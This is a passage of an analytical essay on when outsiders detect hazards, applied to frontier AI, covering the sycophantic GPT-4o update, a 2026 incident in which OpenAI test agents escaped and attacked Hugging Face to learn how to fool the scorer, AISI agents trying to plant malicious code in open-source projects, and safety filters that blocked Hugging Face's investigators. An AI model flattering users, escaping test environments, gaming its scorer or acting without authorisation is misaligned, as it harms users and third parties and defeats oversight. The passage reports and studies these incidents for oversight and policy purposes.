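Laurent, in *Can democracy save children's lives?*, objected that the proposal separates knowledge from politics and leaves out how expert advice becomes legitimate. He argued that defending expertise requires sound political representation as well as sound science. Collins and colleagues replied that science and politics may be as hard to separate as the oil and water in an emulsion, but are still distinct. This comparison does not address Laurent's point about legitimacy. The South African case, which both sides discuss, partly supports each of them. Most scientists already agreed about the drugs, yet it took a long campaign by scientists, civil society groups and journalists, and a Constitutional Court ruling in 2002, to change the policy. But the campaigners were right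 about the drugs because they relied on mainstream science.

The other two critics, Subramaniam and Thorpe, stressed mistrust. According to Collins and colleagues, Subramaniam held that the link between science and colonial oppression would alienate the public, and Thorpe pointed to Cumbrian farmers' long-standing resentment of scientists. Either kind of mistrust could stop a group from welcoming an ambassador. Collins and colleagues were wary of relying on Wynne's account of the farmers but regretted the past behaviour of scientific authorities. They conceded that virtual diversity would not by itself repair relations between science and society.

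The philosopher De Canson (2025) argues for giving outsiders more power in *The Epistemic Grounds for Lay Interference in the Conduct of Science*. She discusses people with HIV, long Covid and myalgic encephalomyelitis, a chronic illness. She calls their work "extitutional science", meaning that they work outside scientific institutions but aim to change what happens inside them.

She starts from the fact that data alone never settle a general hypothesis, so scientists also rely on background assumptions, such as which symptoms define a disease or which patients a trial should admit. Patients who pool their experience can notice that an assumption is wrong, even though being ill gives them no direct insight into the biology of the disease. De Canson argues that scientists largely ignore such criticism, so patients need some power to interfere if errors are to be corrected. This directly challenges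 virtual diversity, which relies on scientists to decide whose knowledge to seek out.

Her distinction between methods and biology helps to explain MMR, where parents pooled their experience but drew a conclusion about a biological cause. It doesn't help with the AIDS activists' early campaign against placebos, in which patients and their allies criticised a method. Most activists later gave up that criticism, and if they had been able to end the use of placebos in 1988, researchers would have found it harder to learn which drugs worked. Patients with a right to interfere would therefore still need someone other than the researcher they were criticising to judge their criticisms.

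### Five conditions

The scholars in this dispute mostly ask who should take part. Comparing the ten cases suggests five conditions under which outsiders helped to find a hazard: they had repeated contact with the system or its effects, the harm appeared soon and near its cause, the claim could be checked, people were free to discuss the evidence, and an institution was obliged to answer. None of the scholars above has proposed this list. It is a hypothesis that would have to be tested on other cases, because it was drawn from these ten.

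The British farmworkers learned from repeated contact with the chemical. Someone who sprays on dozens of days in different weather learns how often the wind blows it back. The parents who blamed MMR saw their children every day but saw the first injection only once. People need repeated contact with the suspected cause as well as with the person harmed. Pooling single experiences can make up for a lack of repeated contact, as long as someone collects them without favouring the ones that fit the suspicion. Even long contact teaches people only what they can perceive, and the Cumbrian farmers could not perceive caesium.

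The second condition is that the harm appears soon after its cause and close to it. In Flint the lead was invisible, but the corrosion that released it soon turned the water brown, which gave residents a reason to have it tested. In Woburn, years could pass between a child's exposure and a diagnosis of leukaemia. A coincidence is also easiest to mistake for an effect when it follows quickly, as the MMR case shows. This condition therefore makes people more likely to report false hazards as well as to notice real ones.

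Telling correct lay claims from mistaken ones requires a way to check them. A laboratory could test Flint's water, and researchers could use Danish registers to test the parents' claim about MMR, but Woburn had too few cases for a firm answer. Insisting on a check may lead people to study whatever is easiest to measure, as researchers in Flint did when they pursued the lead and left the rashes until it was too late. Officials should record complaints that nobody can yet test, and collect samples while the exposure continues.

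Freedom to discuss the evidence helped in Flint too, where a resident could read the city's documents, while Cumbrian farmers with ties to Sellafield kept their suspicions from the press. But open discussion can also bias the evidence it spreads. One mother in Wakefield's study began to suspect MMR only after another mother had raised the possibility. Two such reports are weaker evidence than two from people who have never met. Investigators can reduce the problem by recording each person's account, with dates, before people compare stories.

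The last condition is that the institution has to respond to lay participants. The AIDS researchers needed volunteers, so they had a practical reason to listen, and seats on committees later made the activists' influence more secure. In Cambridge the council could make the residents' recommendations binding. De Canson's claim that scientists seldom take up patients' criticism unprompted suggests that such pressure is often necessary.

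A reply alone may achieve little. The pesticides committee replied to the farmworkers' dossier within nine months, but it did not get anyone to measure what farmworkers absorbed on an ordinary working day. A useful obligation would require an institution that rejects a claim for lack of evidence to say what evidence would change its decision, and to help collect it when the people making the claim cannot.

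## Frontier AI hazards that users, operators and workers can detect

Some hazards from frontier AI appear in everyday use, where people with no training in AI can notice them, much as farmworkers noticed torn gloves. Users see what a chatbot writes. Operators, who run websites and software, see what AI agents do to their systems. (An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, using software tools.) Developers' employees and contractors see how companies train and test the models. In 2025 and 2026 people in all three groups noticed problems that a developer had missed or had not acted on. They were less able to say what had caused a problem or how common it was.

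### The flattering update of GPT-4o

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it put pleasing users ahead of giving honest advice. It flattered them, confirmed their doubts, and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. People soon complained online. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model encouraged users to stop taking their medication and agreed with conspiracy theories.

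OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it was clear something was wrong, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The update had passed OpenAI's tests. Automated tests measured its skill at mathematics, coding and conversation. Safety tests dealt mainly with harm by malicious users, though they also covered questions about suicide and health. In an A/B test, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings and habits with those of other users. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the tests required for release measured it.

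OpenAI also had experts talk to each new model before release. Some of them said this one "felt" slightly off. But the figures were favourable, and OpenAI released the update because users in the A/B test had liked it. It later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test was a poor check because people tend to like flattery. It counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which were also among the signals OpenAI used to train the update. A model trained to win approval will probably do well in a test that measures approval, even if its advice is bad. Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) later ran two experiments on sycophantic models with 1,604 people. Participants became more convinced they were right in a personal conflict and less willing to repair it, but they rated the flattering answers as better.

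The people who complained in April were users too, but they could explain in a post that the chatbot had just praised an absurd plan, whereas a thumbs-up records only that someone liked an answer. There were also far more users than in a test group. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If one user in 100,000 was alarmed enough to post an example, a test group of 100,000 would contain one such person and the whole user base would contain 5,000.

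Users could also compare the new behaviour with what they were used to, see the fault as soon as it appeared, and repeat one another's questions to check it. OpenAI did not have to respond to users, but it had a commercial reason to. In its account, the company mentions "internal signals, including user feedback", so it is hard to say how much public complaints contributed to the decision to withdraw the update.

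OpenAI said one of its biggest lessons was how many people had started to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of a year earlier. Like the committee that judged 2,4,5-T, OpenAI had tested the product for an outdated pattern of use.

GPT-4o's flattery was unusually easy to notice because it affected nearly everyone and gave people funny or shocking examples to post. Dai and colleagues point out that many serious faults affect only a few people and don't produce examples that anyone would share. Some users also provoked extreme answers on purpose, so the posts showed what the model could do but not how often it did so.

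### Reports of psychological harm

Recognising flattery is much easier than showing that it made someone ill. A *New York Times* article by Kashmir Hill, which prompted Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on sycophancy, described people sent "spiraling" by a chatbot's answers. As in the MMR case, some of these people would have become ill anyway, so their stories alone don't show that the chatbot caused the illness.

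Hannah Jongsma and colleagues (2019) pooled studies from many countries and found about 27 new cases of psychotic illness a year for every 100,000 people. At that rate, the number of new cases among 500 million people in the four days when the update was most widely in use would be about

500,000,000 × 27/100,000 × 4/365 ≈ 1,500

If the update raised the rate by a tenth, there would be about 150 more cases. The other 1,500 families could give an equally convincing account, at least where the person had been using ChatGPT heavily. These figures are rough because ChatGPT's users are not representative of the world's population.

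Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues (2025), from MIT and OpenAI, tested some of the suspected harms in a four-week chatbot trial with 981 people. They randomly assigned people to use text or one of two voices, and to have different kinds of conversation. Those who used the chatbot most were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end. But participants chose how much to use it, and lonely people may talk to chatbots more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it could not show whether using one makes people lonelier.

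Cheng's experiments are better evidence of cause, because participants were randomly assigned to the flattering model. But they measured attitudes after short conversations and did not study illness. Dai and colleagues cite an analysis of posts on a ChatGPT forum, which found that people wrote much more about using it for therapy, companionship or emotional support after GPT-4o's release in May 2024. Anyone could have spotted the trend almost as it happened, but forum posts cannot show how common this use was or how it affected people.

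In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.07 per cent of its weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in their conversations. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 people. The estimate does not distinguish people who were already ill from people whom the chatbot made worse.

In the MMR case, parents had to remember when a child's symptoms began, but a chat log records what the model wrote and when. OpenAI also assigns versions at random when it runs an A/B test, so it could compare the groups' signs of distress as well as their ratings. Outsiders can't easily do this because they have neither the logs nor the assignments.

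### Hugging Face and the software maintainer

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. The models, running as agents, escaped from the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The dates below come mainly from *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), and the first comes from *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* (Metz and Stone).

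| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal OpenAI team notices that models under test are reaching the internet |
| 11–13 July | The attack on Hugging Face is at its height |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | An internal monitoring tool at OpenAI raises an alert |
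| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI says so publicly |

Hugging Face therefore told the public about the attack four days before OpenAI traced it. It is less clear whether the disclosure helped OpenAI do so. According to the Israeli news site CTech, Reuters cited two people who said OpenAI realised its agent was responsible only after reading Hugging Face's post, but Reuters could not establish why OpenAI's staff had checked their logs that weekend.

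Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the discovery to the company's monitoring, which used a language model to sort suspicious signals from ordinary ones. Its staff were outsiders to OpenAI, but they were security professionals, not lay people. They worked out the intruder's actions from more than 17,000 recorded events and recognised that it was an autonomous AI system, but could not tell whose it was. Like the families in Woburn, they knew that something was wrong before anyone had established the source.

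The developers' own safeguards made the attack harder to investigate. Hugging Face first tried to analyse it with leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the material because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company instead used a freely downloadable model, which a smaller firm might not have had the equipment to run.

OpenAI then gave two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work. The groups concluded that the agents had attacked mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. No victim could have discovered this motive from its own records. Another firm, Modal Labs, confirmed on 28 July that the attack had also affected one of its customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026).

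An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, involved a member of the public more directly. AISI ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with several models. In ten runs, an agent took unauthorised action on the live internet. There were 19 such actions in all, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project, which is software that anyone may inspect and propose changes to. The project's maintainers, who may be volunteers or employees, decide which changes to accept.

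According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the maintainer whom the agent approached rejected the code, and the institute found no evidence of harm. Someone who has reviewed hundreds of proposed changes can often tell when one is odd, without knowing how AI models work. But the maintainer did not raise the alarm, and the institute discovered the incident through its own monitoring of network traffic.

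One refusal is also little evidence of how well maintainers would do in general. If each maintainer caught 95 per cent of malicious proposals, an agent that approached 100 projects would have a 99 per cent chance of getting at least one accepted, because the chance of all 100 being caught is only about 0.006 (0.95¹⁰⁰). People deceived maintainers before AI agents could. In 2024 the engineer Andres Freund found a backdoor in a widely used compression program after he noticed that logins were taking about half a second longer than usual. The person who planted it had spent more than two years gaining the trust of the project's maintainer.

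Operators do not always notice incidents involving their own systems. Australia's government learned of an incident involving the portal for Medicare, its public health insurance system, only months later, from OpenAI. Operators can report only activity that their systems record and their staff examine, and an AI agent that breaks nothing may look like any other visitor. In such cases the developer's logs may hold the only clear evidence, and the public depends on the developer to read them and tell the people affected.

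### What staff, contractors and data labellers see

Before each of the two OpenAI failures, someone inside the company noticed a warning sign. Expert testers sensed that something was wrong with the GPT-4o update, and an internal team saw models reaching the internet about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI acknowledged that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The staff had relevant experience and were free to speak to their employer, but nothing obliged the company to act on what they noticed. Hindsight makes such signals look clearer than they were, and a company testing many models must receive many false alarms.

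Contractors and data labellers can detect problems in training data and in their own working conditions. Labellers read a model's answers, rate them, and mark violent or abusive text so that developers can train models to avoid it. They know which instructions are ambiguous, how little time they have for each answer, and which kinds of bad answer keep coming back. Ratings made under these conditions may be less careful than the developer assumes. In 2023 *Time* reported that workers in Kenya, whom the contractor Sama employed to label abusive text for OpenAI, earned less than $2 an hour. Some described lasting distress, a harm of AI development that the labellers were the first to know about.

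Confidentiality agreements discourage people from reporting what they see. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after journalists revealed it. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking companies to let staff raise concerns about risk anonymously with boards, regulators and independent experts.

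California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI in force since January 2026, forbids developers to retaliate against employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, which it defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. This partly obliges them to answer reports. But the law protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so it doesn't cover a labeller at a contractor. It also wouldn't have covered a tester who told a regulator that GPT-4o was too flattering, unless the tester could link the flattery to a catastrophic risk.

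The European Union's whistleblower directive protects contractors and the self-employed as well as employees, and was due to cover breaches of the AI Act from August 2026. But it applies only to hazards that involve a breach of the law, and many do not.

### The arithmetic of rare faults

A fault too rare for any one person to recognise can still affect many people. If 1.2 billion users each have one conversation a week, and a dangerous fault occurs in one conversation in ten million, it will occur about 120 times a week. Yet a person who has one conversation a week for 50 years has only about a 1 in 3,800 chance of encountering it, and those who do will probably assume it was a one-off.

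If one in 100 affected users reports the fault, there will be about 62 reports a year. If these are spread evenly over 12 reporting channels that share no information, each channel will receive about five a year.

Even a single channel will struggle if the fault resembles ordinary complaints. Let *N* be the number of conversations in some period, *f* the rate of the fault, *r* the share of affected users who report it, and *B* the number of similar reports that would arrive anyway. The number of reports in a period varies by chance, typically by about √*B*. A common rule of thumb is to investigate when the excess is more than three times that, so the fault will stand out if

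*N* × *f* × *r* > 3√*B*

If 400 similar reports about other faults arrive each week and one affected user in 100 files a report, a fault must occur in at least one in 200,000 conversations to stand out within a week. With a year of data, the threshold falls to about one in 1.4 million, so a fault that occurs in one in ten million conversations would still be missed. A year of data would be enough to detect that fault if better questions on the form separated it from most of the others, leaving only four similar reports a week.

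American officials already monitor vaccines by collecting reports of bad reactions, which is how myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, came to attention after Covid-19 vaccination. Dai and colleagues propose a similar scheme for AI, in which people report bad experiences with a particular system, an administrator pools the reports over time, and certain patterns trigger action. They knew of no such public scheme in mainstream use for AI. A developer could run one, but it would then control both the evidence and the response.

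### Reporting channels in 2026

Existing AI incident databases mostly record news events. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from anyone, and the OECD runs a monitor that searches the news. Like published case studies, these databases overrepresent striking cases, and a single entry for a newspaper story about a chatbot does not show how often the same fault occurs.

Flaw disclosure, a more technical practice borrowed from software security, means reporting a fault to those who can fix it. In 2025 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed standard reports, a centre to pass them to every affected developer, and legal protection for people who test AI systems in good faith. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) makes similar recommendations. Testers need protection because probing a model for faults can break its terms of use, and developers can close their accounts.

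*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 reporting channels run by developers, security agencies and databases. Only three let people report anonymously. One form had seven fields and another had 53. Many AI researchers did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had channels, so ordinary users are even less likely to know. Eight of the 12 channels coordinated with other organisations, but there was little sign that developers told competitors about faults their models might share.

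In response, Longpre and colleagues built a reporting form, also called FLARE-AI. It has six required questions, with others added only where relevant, and can send one report to many developers and databases at once. This would make reports less scattered, and the questions about the exact model and version could help distinguish one fault from another. They consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, but list no groups of ordinary users or data labellers among them. The team has not yet measured whether the form brings in more reports or gets faults fixed sooner.

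New laws require developers to report some incidents, but mostly after serious harm. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the laws' definitions. The EU's AI Act counts an incident as serious if it leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. New York has adopted the same definition of the term.

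This definition may not cover even the attack on Hugging Face. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury, and nobody was reported hurt. A model that deceives its developer to get round controls also counts, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside an evaluation designed to provoke the deception. OpenAI's agents were being evaluated on their hacking skills, so lawyers could argue either way about whether that exception applies.

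Sidhu and colleagues also found no widely adopted system for recording near misses in AI, such as a maintainer rejecting malicious code. Aviation has had one for decades. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), NASA collects confidential safety reports for the US aviation regulator, so pilots can admit a mistake without giving their names to the body that licenses them. *The California Report* also cautions that the reliability of reports has to be weighed against the cost of processing them. A chatbot with a billion users could attract far more reports than any airline system, many of them mistaken or malicious.

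Automated monitoring cannot fully replace people. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which 38.3 per cent of incidents were reported by people rather than automated monitors. The analysis covers technical faults in running services, so it is weak evidence about slow harms such as dependence, which monitors are probably worse at detecting.

Pooled reporting may be easiest to start in workplaces. Dai and colleagues describe a hospital system that collects healthcare workers' reports about an AI tool for writing medical notes. The reports are meant to reveal patterns, such as repeated mistakes about medicines that patients must take on a schedule. A nurse or doctor can recognise such an error without knowing how the model works, and each report includes the tool's text and the clinician's corrections, so someone else can check it. The hospital can also stop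 paying for the tool, which gives the vendor a reason to respond.

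## Frontier AI hazards that outside experience does not reveal

A nurse can recognise a wrong dose in an AI tool's notes because she has seen thousands of correct ones. Nobody has comparable experience with a model helping a beginner make a biological weapon, or with AI systems taking over AI research within a few years. Before a model is released, only the developer's staff and invited evaluators see how it behaves. The table compares these three hazards against four of the conditions that helped outsiders in the earlier cases. Whether an institution must respond to outsiders depends more on the law than on the hazard.

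| Condition | Help with biological weapons | Dangerous behaviour in an unreleased model | Rapid automation of AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated contact | Nobody | Staff and invited evaluators | Staff, and only with its early stages |
| Harm soon and near its cause | An attack could come long after the conversation | Perhaps only after release | Harm could come through later models |
| A way to check claims | Partly, with harmless substitutes | Yes, for people with access | Only for the early stages |
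| Freedom to discuss the evidence | Little, since details could help an attacker | Confidentiality agreements limit it | Developers hold most of the evidence |

### Novices in a laboratory

Virologists come closest to having practical experience of biological weapons, but they know more about what trained people can do in a laboratory than about what beginners can do. To learn about beginners, researchers have had to run their own studies.

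*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind, held in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants, who had little or no laboratory experience, had eight weeks to attempt five tasks. Together the tasks resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that does not cause disease. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use leading language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Neither group was taught any techniques except safety, and the models ran without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests.

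Four of the people with models (5.2 per cent) and five of those without them (6.6 per cent) completed the three central tasks. The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut a beginner's chance of success by three-quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half.

Subject specialists and experienced forecasters greatly overestimated how many beginners would succeed, predicting 12 per cent without models and 27 per cent with them. But their predicted ratio of 2.25 lies inside the trial's interval, so the result does not refute their view that models would more than double the success rate. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times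 as likely, though the range was also consistent with no effect.

The novices in this trial were its subjects and did not help design it, but they learned something about the models that other people had not. Over the eight weeks, those with models came to think them less helpful, while those without became more convinced that models would have helped them. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

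Models helped novices much more with tasks done on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. One explanation for the gap is that laboratory work needs manual skill that text cannot teach. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) offers another, based on the laboratory participants' chats and notebooks. The mid-2025 models had often given wrong advice on planning steps that needed no manual skill, and newer models no longer made several of these mistakes. Many participants whom the original study had counted as requesting the right materials later used the wrong ones. The novices' own notebooks therefore contained evidence that corrected the specialists' account, although other specialists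 had to read them to find it.

No trial covers every step needed for an attack. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the molecular biologist Steph Guerra explains that an attacker would also have to obtain materials, test the agent and release it, and that specialists can assess only parts of this process. Her team found it cheap and easy to remove the safeguards from models that anyone can download.

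Secrecy makes outside criticism harder still. An advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security judged whether Hong and colleagues could safely publish. One member represented the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that helped fund the trial, although the funders had no authority over its design. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab will have £100 million from the government and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. If the companies pay in full, they will provide two-thirds of the lab's funding, and its findings could lead to restrictions on their products. People who cannot see the evidence have to judge the lab's work partly by who funds it, although this funding does not make the work unsound.

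### Models that only their developers have seen

Before release, a model has no users to complain and no operators to examine their records. Hugging Face could investigate OpenAI's agents in July 2026 only because the agents had left their test environment. If they had planned the same attack but failed to get out, the evidence would have stayed in OpenAI's logs, where outsiders could not have seen it, whatever their expertise.

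The automation of AI research is different because nobody, inside or outside a company, has been through it. The worry is that each model would help to build the next, so that progress would speed up. Suppose a developer takes 12 months to produce a new model, and that each later model takes a fraction *r* of the time the previous one took. The total time for any number of further models can never exceed

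12 / (1 − *r*) months

If *r* is 0.8, an unlimited series of models would fit into 60 months. No real series would continue indefinitely, and shortages of chips, electricity or good ideas could keep *r* at 1 or above, so that development would not speed up at all. But even a short series would leave risk assessors short of time. At 0.8, the seventh model would take only about three months, so a three-month safety study would finish just as the next model arrived. People who worked through the mechanisation of farms or car plants know how machines replace jobs, but those machines did not design their successors, so that experience is little help in estimating *r*. Developers could measure *r* as they went along, but outsiders would depend on them to publish the figures.

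### What a clean record can show

People often cite the absence of past disasters as evidence of safety. If something goes wrong with probability *p* in each of *n* independent trials, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n* when *n* is large. After *n* trials without a failure, one can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

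Suppose a developer runs 10,000 tests and never sees the model sabotage its task. The rate of sabotage could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a million uses would lead to about 300 acts of sabotage. To show the rate is below one in ten million, the developer would need about 30 million tests with no sabotage.

The tests must also be independent. If the 10,000 are small variations on ten scenarios, and the model behaves much the same way within each scenario, then *n* is nearer to 10 and the rate could be as high as about 26 per cent. (For so few trials, 3/*n* is slightly too high.) The bound also applies only to conditions like those tested. A model may behave differently afterwards if it can tell when someone is testing it, or if it later gets access to new tools.

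A clean record can be convincing when there are enough trials. Researchers have made recombinant bacteria millions of times without the harm that critics feared in 1976. The record for AI is far shorter. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and if each year since then counts as a trial, there have been about four. At 95 per cent confidence, four years without a catastrophe are compatible with a chance of catastrophe as high as 53 per cent a year (1 − 0.05^(1/4)). Four years are too few to rule out a chance that high, but they are not evidence for it either. The early years are also poor evidence about today's models, because the models of 2022 were much weaker.

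### Specialists and the choice of harms

There is a good case for leaving the identification of these hazards to specialists. They can run the tests and understand the results, and some can discuss pathogens without publicly revealing how to make them. People without access to the tests have to estimate the danger mostly from what others say.

But specialists' own estimates differ widely. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a panel of 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030. If the 18 were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be more than 1 − 0.9^18, or about 85 per cent. They are not independent, since the same careless developer or hostile government could cause several of them, but the panel's view is still alarming. By contrast, forecasters with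 good records in prediction tournaments put catastrophic risk from AI at 2 to 12 per cent by 2100, according to *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026).

Much of the difference may come from how "catastrophic" is defined. The expert panel's examples were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, and Hurricane Katrina alone exceeded the financial threshold. Whoever chose these definitions had to decide whether a large financial loss belongs in the same category as a million deaths, and knowledge of virology or computer science could not settle that question.

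Experts also choose which harms to ask about. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues surveyed 4,260 AI researchers in the summer of 2024 and compared some of the answers with 2023 British surveys of the public (*What are AI researchers worried about?*, 2026). From a list of possible harms, both groups most often chose disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. The public's fourth most common choice was worse customer service, and the researchers' was less social contact. The two groups differed much more about benefits. Fewer than 1 per cent of the researchers thought AI could not improve people's lives, compared with 36 per cent of the public.

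Only 3 per cent of the researchers named existential risk when asked what one thing worried them most. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that policymakers should concentrate on harms that already concern the public. The 3 per cent figure supports this less than it seems to, because another 11 per cent named malicious use, which could include biological weapons, and 4 per cent named alignment and control. A researcher could also think a catastrophe fairly likely and still worry more about something else. According to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), roughly 40 per cent of the researchers in an earlier survey put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10 per cent. O'Donovan and colleagues object that such surveys treat researchers as though they could foresee the future. That criticism is fair, but it applies equally to researchers who expect no catastrophe.

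### What one framework covers

Developers make these choices for their own models in their safety frameworks. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, revised in September 2025, is organised around "critical capability levels", which describe abilities that could lead to severe harm without extra safeguards. The levels cover help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and the acceleration or automation of AI research. The framework also sets out an early approach to models that might evade human control. It therefore addresses all three hazards in the table, and few people outside the field would have written a better list of severe dangers.

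The framework leaves out less sudden harms, such as lost jobs, unfair decisions and emotional dependence on chatbots, though Google deals with some of these under other policies. A model that flattered its users as GPT-4o did would probably not reach the level for manipulation, which concerns severe, large-scale harm.

The framework also does not state how much risk is too much. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* distinguishes a capability threshold, such as "the model can help a beginner make a dangerous virus", from a risk threshold, such as "the chance of a million deaths must not rise by more than one in a million". Risk thresholds are more principled but harder to use, because nobody can yet estimate the probabilities reliably. Companies therefore rely on capability thresholds, often with no margin for error, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). The paper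 adds that there is little guidance on combining different kinds of harm, such as deaths, financial losses and the erosion of trust, into one judgement.

A capability threshold still contains a judgement about acceptable risk, because whoever set it decided that abilities just below it were tolerable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reports no sign that the company asked the public about that judgement. It scores the framework at 10 per cent for consulting the public or regulators, and only because research and industry discussions had informed the levels.

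### How much risk the public will accept

Accepting a risk is different from estimating it. In a survey of 933 Australians, 94 per cent expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Noetel, who worked on the survey, puts the risk of death per flight at 1 in 30 million. By the rule above, demonstrating that rate would take about 90 million flights without a death. Airlines can build up that record because they run tens of millions of flights a year, but nobody can repeat the arrival of powerful AI that many times.

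The aviation answer is better read as a demand for strictness than as an exact figure. Respondents' judgments of direct trade-offs are more informative. Eighty per cent would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5 to 0.5 per cent, though they might still find 0.5 per cent too high. Half would refuse a 1 per cent risk in return for solving climate change and living 20 years longer.

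Polls on AI can also leave out the drawbacks of a policy. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found that 86 per cent of 1,007 likely American voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. Few people would reject an off switch if no drawbacks were mentioned. The institute also seeks to inform policymakers about AI, which is another reason to look closely at the poll's wording.

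Deliberation, in which people hear evidence and discuss it before answering, deals with some of these problems. In October 2025 the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* brought together 202 people from across the United States and another 52 from Colorado, and compared them with control groups, which Britain's GM debate lacked. But the participants discussed algorithms that make decisions about people, not generative AI, so the exercise covered none of the three hazards here.

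The public can occasionally point to a hazard as well. In the Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023), people asked to rank AI risks cared more about good governance than about any specific danger, but they also worried about relying too much on technology they did not understand. The project recommended tests for overreliance and close monitoring after release. According to the Citizens Foundation, OpenAI had sent the poll to some ChatGPT users and joined six participants at a roundtable. OpenAI said it had considered the findings. Eighteen months later, it was surprised by how many people relied on GPT-4o for personal advice. Overreliance is a different problem from flattery, but tests for it might have shown OpenAI sooner how people were using the chatbot.

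For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) surveyed 166 experts and held a public consultation. Participants generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, that outsiders should be able to verify them, and that companies might underestimate risks, deliberately or not, and so stay below a threshold. They did not agree on how to justify any particular threshold. A citizens' panel could help with that, because the disagreement is partly about values.

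Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, proposes a sensible division of labour. Citizens' assemblies would decide how much risk is acceptable, set limits in advance on what officials may do in an emergency, and later review whether institutions acted properly. They would not diagnose technical failures, because diagnosis needs speed, specialist knowledge and sometimes secrecy. The review is the weak point, because an assembly that cannot follow the technical evidence may not notice when an institution presents it selectively.

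### The Cambridge board as a model

The residents on the Cambridge board of 1976 had no experience of the hazard, but they questioned scientists closely enough to recommend workable rules. Their success may not fully answer that problem, because they could ask the universities for laboratory plans and safety reports, the federal guidelines were public, and any biologist with a suitable laboratory could study whether *E. coli* survived in the gut.

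A panel on frontier AI would start with much less information. The developer owns the unreleased model, the records of its tests and often the tests themselves. METR and Redwood examined transcripts of the attack on Hugging Face because OpenAI supplied them. A panel could copy Cambridge's procedure and still see only what the company chose to show it. It would need a law that let it demand documents, and independent evaluators who chose which records to inspect. For biological hazards, evaluators with security clearance could read the details and tell the panel whether they supported the company's conclusion.

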